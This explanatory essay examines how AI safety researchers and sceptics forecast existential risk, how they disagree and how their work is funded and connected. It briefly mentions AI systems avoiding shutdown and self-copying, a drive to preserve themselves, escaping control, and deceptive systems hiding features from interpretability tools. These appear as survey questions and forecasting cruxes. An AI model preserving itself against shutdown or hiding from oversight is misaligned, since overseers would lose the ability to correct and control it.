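Researchers cannot yet check forecasts about whether AI will destroy humanity, so experiments on that question can measure only whether argument changes people's minds. The largest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 80 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions) and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, biological threats and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them.

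The institute paid participants for accuracy. Because it could not wait until 2100 to check their forecasts, it used "reciprocal scoring" for distant questions, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the most. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup,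 against 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament was in part a debate between people near the movement and people outside it.

The two groups agreed more about what to do. Participants had to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share.

In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for confirmation when there is little risk of an embarrassing correction. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how much risk other people would see. People whose colleagues nearly all share a fear might well make that mistake, although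 the tournament did not test that explanation.

Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another, and suggests this may be because they had already spent many hours discussing forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring, which is meant to identify good judgement, may therefore have rewarded membership of a close-knit group.

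Participants who discussed the results on EA's forum offered more mundane reasons for the stalemate. Just over half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Each team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, who exchanged written comments, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. The estimates may also depend on how the questions were worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that.

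### Two camps look for the source of their disagreement

The institute tried a smaller format in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The institute found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider EA community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would most change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

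By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% among worried participants and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Much of this small change had little to do with the discussions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

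Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the opposing case does not explain the gap. This is evidence against critics who think the movement has never listened to its opponents. It also gives less reason to expect that introducing the two sides to each other would help. But the organisers picked people from opposite ends of the range, and a dispute between colleagues 10 points apart might go differently.

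The best crux was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. The finding would matter a great deal to both sides, and would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by its 1% chance, however, that rise comes to only about 0.009 percentage points. Taking both groups together, the institute expected the crux to close only about 5% of the gap.

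Some apparent disagreements turned out to be small. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or great misery within the next thousand years. The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

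The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points are background assumptions, not facts that the other side had overlooked. Longino says people need outsiders to notice such assumptions, but in this case the participants noticed theirs and kept them.

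Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence. Relying on peers in this way could also keep a whole group from changing its view, if each member waits for someone else to do so first.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares what happened with what each group had expected. Four questions concerned progress in AI, and this was the probability that each group had given to the result that occurred:

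| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test across many school and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts came closer every time. They gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they are hardly independent, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Together they are probably much closer in strength to the evidence from a single question.

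The experts were not more accurate on other subjects. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply extending the current trend, and accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

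The evidence so far gives some support to the worried group's view of how fast AI would improve, but not yet to its view of how dangerous AI will be. However, the sceptics in the smaller study largely accepted that powerful AI would come and could do great harm, and disagreed with the worried group mostly about timing. Faster progress than they expected should therefore raise their estimates of the risk before 2100.

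Superforecasters do seem to have changed their views. In the tournament they gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a newer panel, in which the median superforecaster expects it by 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Four months of argument had not changed superforecasters' minds, but events appear to have done so, though the comparison is rough because the panels and definitions differ.

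In a survey, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this outlook as fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents' median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%), and for a test of machine-learning engineering, but 20 points too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks.

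The forecasters were less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Like the most worried participants in the tournament, they overestimated how much other people shared their concern.

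Prominent forecasters also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that in 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates for artificial general intelligence earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This doesn't prove imitation, since people who read the same news should often revise in the same direction, but ten such forecasts amount to fewer than ten independent opinions.

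### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may know the truth and have a financial reason to hide it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

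The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants. They left about half under the old rules. For the rest, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Because the rule changes were introduced together, the trial can't cleanly show how much each one contributed.

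Shared ideology played no evident part in these false reports, and the researchers reduced them without changing anyone's opinions. The trial therefore supports the view that money weakens accountability, at least where the auditor knows the right answer.

### From students and smokestacks to AI companies

Much of the Gujarat design would transfer to tests that a second team can repeat. A common fund, rather than the developer, could pay an outside group to check whether a model helps people make weapons. Someone other than the developer could choose the group, and other engineers could rerun a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few leading developers and few teams able to test their systems. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish factories, and without such a regulator an honest report may change little.

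Repeated measurement is less useful for judging whether a system is safe overall. If every evaluator in the pool trained in the same community, assigning them at random would remove the financial tie but not any blind spots they share.

The experiments on dissent apply less directly to organisations. The students risked nothing by disagreeing, and the researchers had told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them held facts the others lacked. An employee who objects to a release may risk a bonus, a friendship or a job, and nobody can tell the team that a better answer exists. An organisation can still copy one part of the procedure by asking people to write down their view before they hear anyone else's. That would stop early agreement from hiding any doubts.

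It could also borrow the search for cruxes by having those who favour a release and those who oppose it record, before a test, which results would change their minds. This would make it harder to explain a bad result away later. The 2023 collaboration suggests that such an agreement would settle only part of the dispute, since the best crux its participants found in eight weeks left about 95% of the gap between them.

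## Surveys of who belongs and what they believe

The forecasting studies compared people in or near the AI safety movement with sceptics outside it. Researchers have to survey members to learn how much they agree with one another, which is difficult because nobody has a list of members. Survey teams reach people they already know, or whoever reads the forum where they advertise.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers they had invited, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

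The answers vary widely for a supposedly uniform group, but none was below 5%. That is about forty times the median sceptic's final estimate for an AI catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The summit's question was broader, since it also covered dangers other than AI, but none of the 59 respondents seems to have thought the risk remote, and people who do think so rarely make a career of working on it.

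The leaders agreed more closely about timing. They estimated when AI would have an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers about full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a higher bar, and AI has advanced quickly since 2023, but neither explains why the leaders' answers were so close together.

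One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook, recommended memos by prominent members, polled the guests and then reported the results as what "leaders" agreed on. The memos promoted work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the guests' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

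### Who belongs

The EA Survey, run by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reaches far more people, with 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of those who answered each question, 68.8% were men, 75% were White, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 4.5% on the right. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, which may partly reflect where EA has recruited.

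The membership has changed slowly. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014 and 67.9% in 2018, and their share has stayed near that level since. The share of White respondents fell from 83.4% in 2018 to 75%, and the median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31. The centre-left has grown, while libertarians make up a smaller share than in the early years.

Rethink Priorities matched some respondents across the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Of those who called themselves left-wing in 2022 and answered again, 27% had moved to the centre-left. Only 12 of the 79 people on the right or centre-right in 2022 (15%) answered again, compared with about 25% of those on the left and centre-left. The numbers are small, and the data don't distinguish people who left EA from people who skipped the survey, but the pattern fits Cremer's suspicion that people who feel out of place drift away.

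Many EA members work on global poverty or animal welfare, or simply give money, so they are a different group from AI safety staff. The best source on the staff is a survey by AE Studio, a technology company that also does research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, most under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The write-up puts the ratio of men to women at nine to one, but its own chart shows 84% men, which is closer to five to one.

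In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 81% of the 4,260 AI researchers they surveyed in mid-2024 were male. The AI safety movement's gender imbalance therefore seems to come mostly from the wider field.

The gender imbalance may still affect what the movement believes. Women in the AE Studio sample were more likely than men to want alignment research to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think it requires a background in computer science, mathematics or engineering. But 84% of the 125 respondents were men, so these comparisons rest on about 20 women at most.

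### Misjudging colleagues

Berg and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed with each of a series of statements about alignment, and then how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how accurately people in the community judge its overall views.

Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Most also rejected the idea that making AI safer is incompatible with making it more capable, but they predicted that the community would accept it. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. More than 55% wanted the field to become more multidisciplinary, but expected others to be lukewarm. Respondents were also more hopeful about progress on alignment than they thought their colleagues were.

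Respondents accurately judged which lines of research their peers found promising, perhaps because people reveal these opinions through the projects they choose. By contrast, someone can work on safety for years without colleagues learning when that person expects powerful AI to arrive.

These respondents underestimated how many others agreed with them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It can keep people from voicing an opinion that most of their group holds. Berg and colleagues liken the result to the false-consensus effect, but that term usually describes people who overestimate agreement.

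Suppose seven members of a ten-person team privately doubt that AGI will arrive within five years, but each guesses that only three people do. Team members speak up only if they expect at least half the team to agree, so all seven stay quiet. The three believers think seven people hold their view, so they talk freely. A director at the meeting hears three people support the short forecast and nobody oppose it, and may plan the year's work around it. New staff at the meeting will get the same impression of what the team thinks.

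The team already has plenty of variety, so hiring more doubters would add little if each one made the same wrong guess. An anonymous poll before the meeting would show, with little effort, that there are seven doubters. Once two or three of them speak, the others may revise their guesses and join them, so this kind of silence can end quickly.

Fear can keep people quiet even when they judge their colleagues' views correctly. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) describes an employee of a leading AI company who said he would have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to send him a promise to sign if five, ten or some other number of their colleagues did. Such a pledge helps with both fear and misjudgement of colleagues'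 views, because nobody has to sign alone and everyone learns how many others agree.

A reader who appeared to work at OpenAI disagreed with the statement but urged colleagues who supported it to sign. This reader knew of nobody at the company who had suffered for signing an earlier petition in favour of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Another reader replied that employees may worry more about how the company might treat signatories later than about how it treats them now.

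The AE Studio result may instead reflect an unrepresentative sample. The team recruited nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible one. If people with moderate views were more willing to fill in the form, respondents may have judged the wider community correctly. Respondents may also have thought of famous researchers when they pictured "the community". However, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and many other organisations took part, and 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The summit answers from 2026 also suggest that very short forecasts are less common than their prominence implies, since only 22% of those leaders saw an even chance of AGI by 2030.

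Respondents could also comment in their own words. A language model condensed the comments, and Berg and colleagues describe a community seen as "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders". Some respondents worried that the field lacks ways to correct itself or to measure whether its research has any effect. These complaints came from people inside the field, but Berg and colleagues do not say how many raised them.

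### Experts who are less worried

If members of the movement share expectations that other AI specialists reject, the difference should show up when both groups answer the same questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements to 111 AI experts. These are the average ratings for four of them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

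| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were exaggerated, an off switch would work, and AGI should come soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

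Field also asked how well people knew the movement's ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never come across the term or had only heard of it. People less familiar with such ideas worried less. Scalable oversight, for example, means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

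Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

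Field's experiment is a better test of cause and effect. It randomly assigned participants to read one of several short texts, some of which argued that AI was dangerous, and compared their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. People can't learn a whole literature from a short text, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument.

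The figures for safety researchers come from very few people. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Every average in the safety researchers' column is, after rounding, a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the column describes seven people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, where Field was a fellow. The contrast between groups is so large that it probably holds more widely, but its exact size means little.

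O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. They present the low figure as a corrective to the movement's concerns, but a researcher can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Field cites an earlier survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the organisation behind that survey, which focuses on existential risk, for asking respondents to put a probability on extinction. The two teams asked different questions and got answers that suited their outlooks, so neither number alone shows how unusual the movement's beliefs are.

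### What members argue about

People in the movement who broadly agree on what to expect from AI still disagree about what to do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is AI systems seizing control, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected and judged the field more divided than outsiders may think.

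Tegmark sees two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as it can. The other wants nobody to race towards it. He says the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. Leaders of major AI companies and their opponents signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but when Tegmark offered the 2025 call for a prohibition to the chief executives of all the leading US developers, none signed.

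Other members disputed this division. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls it counterproductive. One reader who leaned towards the first camp complained that advocates of a ban had no workable plan for getting rival governments to agree to one. Another feared that naming the camps would harden them.

Polls suggest that many members mix the two positions. Over 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a 2025 LessWrong poll, the most popular proposal was an immediate pause if the whole world took part. Voters strongly opposed never building AGI and gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone. They also thought it acceptable to work on safety at an AI company, even a less careful one. Only about 30 people voted, so the poll is weak evidence for anything beyond the range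 of opinion.

Leaders at the 2026 summit also disagreed about how much to spend on preventing AI systems from escaping control. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Forecasts therefore affect strategy even among people who take the danger seriously.

Specialists may also disagree more than the wider membership does. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled readers of EA's forum and a separate panel of 14 researchers. About 84% of the readers agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide features from tools that examine their inner workings, while the researchers were nearly evenly split. Commenters pointed out that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animals or digital minds, so the panel was not typical of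 alignment researchers either.

These arguments became more public in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had written a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of deliberately pacing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the accusation prompted Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Tegmark's camps may therefore be less fixed than they looked a year earlier.

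People who campaign for a pause in AI development have good reason to notice when an AI company breaks a safety promise. But they usually expect powerful AI at least as soon as the company does, so they are unlikely to object that its forecast is too dramatic.

### Dropping the label

Some people leave EA because they disagree with it. The member who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on EA's forum wrote that he no longer really thought of himself as part of EA, because most of its money and influence backed those who race to build superintelligence "safely". He feared AI as much as before and thought EA was not taking the danger seriously enough.

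Others keep their distance to protect their reputations. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of EA's main donors and best-known supporters. *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* links the collapse to the habit of calling oneself merely "EA-adjacent". A commenter also attributed the habit to a sense that EA's leaders had betrayed its members and to confusion about what the name now stands for.

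Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thinks it is a bit outdated, though she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

The trend is not universal. Neel Nanda, a well-known AI safety researcher, wrote in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he still identifies as an effective altruist. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism thinks the movement is growing again after several difficult years, despite attacks from the Trump administration. A member at its New York conference in October said that EA is not monolithic and that people interpret its values in different ways.

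No published survey has followed people from before they dropped the label to afterwards, so the claim that they keep their old beliefs rests on individual cases. The insider who wrote of a "tidal wave" of people leaving the label behind has also met graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware of existential risk as a concern. Long-standing members may be dropping the label but keeping their beliefs, which would hide the movement's homogeneity. Some newcomers may also be adopting the name "AI safety" without sharing those beliefs, which would make the movement less homogeneous.

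Both changes make surveys harder to interpret. The 2024 EA Survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 edition, and nobody knows how many of the missing respondents had changed their views, stopped calling themselves effective altruists or ignored the invitation. A regulator who wants to know whether an outside evaluator shares an AI company's assumptions would learn more by asking both for their forecasts than by asking whether their staff are effective altruists.

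## Co-authors, funders and staff: how closely the movement is connected

Labels have become a poor guide to who belongs to the AI safety movement, but its members' publications, grants and jobs leave records of who works with whom, who pays for the work, and sometimes who has lived with the people they now assess. These records don't show what anyone believes, though critics sometimes use them as if they did.

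### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

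Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. Roytburg and Miller called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it fell in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, then mapped the links among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

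The study's main measure is homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, calculated as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field. This share was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the fields counts against each field's own rate but appears only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, the percentages imply about 277 links between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers. Safety researchers therefore have 277 of their 377 links inside their field, ethics researchers have 214 of their 314, and 491 of all 591 links join people in the same field.

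Some of this would happen by chance. If everyone had as many links as now but chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of all links would still join people in the same field. The share would be about 55% for safety researchers and 45% for ethics researchers, because the safety side has more links. The actual rates are about 18 points higher for safety and 24 points higher for ethics. If the study proved that safety researchers shut out other views, it would prove the same of the ethics researchers who criticise them.

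Just over half of the 4,564 authors worked on both subjects and so had mixed scores, but the three percentages are consistent only if every link counted is either within one side or between the two. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of the researchers.

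Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results behind that claim are for authors, not papers. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random in the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people lie on most of the shortest chains in almost any network of this kind, so the concentration is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

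The study's evidence on distance is better. Two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. Roytburg and Miller calculated what share of pairs a chain of a given length connects:

| Pair of researchers | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
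| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were shuffled, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be within five steps of each other, so the gap between the fields is real. But a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. This looks more like one fairly tight field beside a looser one than two isolated groups.

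The labels are also based on research subjects, not beliefs. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution", meaning data unlike a system's training data. An engineer who makes image recognition more reliable in fog could count as a safety researcher while thinking that talk of human extinction is nonsense. The study also leaves out forum posts, company reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), where much of the movement's own work appears. It may therefore miss some of the people the movement's critics have in mind.

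Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, filled part of that gap. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read the full texts and scored each one from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From these scores Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four groups:

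- 95.4% showed "disengagement".
- 72 papers showed "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side acknowledges the other but pursues its own agenda.
- 59 showed "critical bridging", which means setting out the disagreements while looking for problems to work on together.
- 32 showed "radical confrontation", or attempts to discredit the other side.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but the scores don't show whether a paper's silence was deliberate. A paper on biased loan software would get the lowest engagement score simply because rogue AI was irrelevant to its subject. The more useful result is that fewer than 3% of the papers either attacked the other field's position or tried to combine the two. Of these, ethics papers were more likely to attack and safety papers were more likely to try to combine the positions. The movement's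 own literature therefore contains little of the criticism of premises that Longino thinks a community needs.

This doesn't mean the two groups should merge. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, mixed review panels and tests that both fields would use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, such as the opacity of AI systems and weak governance, but warn that merging the communities might dilute independent lines of inquiry. Zollman's simulations give some support to that warning. Ethics researchers could also hold safety researchers to account without writing papers with them, by reading their work, objecting to it and receiving answers.

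### One dominant foundation and a wave of new donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which does not give the foundation's share of the total. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL, that the foundation has directed more than $8 billion to good causes since 2014, but that sum also covers global health, animal welfare and EA itself.

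The accounts of individual organisations show the dependence more clearly. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Many people use Epoch AI's data on AI progress in their forecasts. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer and paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. All three organisations have published findings that embarrass someone in the movement, so the funding has not silenced them. But a reader who checks one organisation's findings against another's is comparing sources with the same funder, and a funder can shift a field's opinions merely by backing work it finds convincing.

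Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers also pay for the programmes that bring people into the field, such as fellowships, online courses, student groups and shared offices. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full-time on AI's catastrophic risks in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation, has taught over 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. The two organisations may define this work differently, but their figures suggest that a large part of the field has taken the same introductory course.

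When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a particular programme of this kind among the most important reasons for their choice of career. Coefficient Giving pays for such programmes and 80,000 Hours runs one, so both have an interest in that result. The survey also missed people who took a course and found the arguments weak, a group that 80,000 Hours concedes is hard to survey.

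The worry is that the largest funder of the training is also the largest funder of the jobs that follow it. A common syllabus isn't in itself a sign of bias, since medical schools have one too. The career guide says that "dedication to the cause is critical" for people who run the programmes. This is sensible advice for a charity that needs motivated staff, but it also resembles the preference for aligned people that Cremer criticised.

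Coefficient Giving's dominance may not last. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. About half of its staff take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch valued the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's contribution at $53 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. The $76 billion total is more than nine times everything Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $7.6 billion.

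Most of this money isn't available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Its value changes with the share price. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable" in its filing.

These donors have worked at the same company, many of them for similar reasons, and much of their wealth depends on its shares. A hundred of them might supply little more independent judgement than a few, although having more donors normally makes a field less likely to share one foundation's blind spots. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, warned in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to reshape their programmes around the available money.

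Karnofsky led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he then acknowledged on LessWrong that many employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

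Some critics expect the new donors to avoid groups that threaten their employer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. The foundation may instead think her campaign is a poor use of money, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains the refusal. The employees' giving will be a better test, because once it begins, anyone who can see the grants will be able to add up how much goes to groups that oppose Anthropic's strategy.

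### Pledges, marriages and friendships

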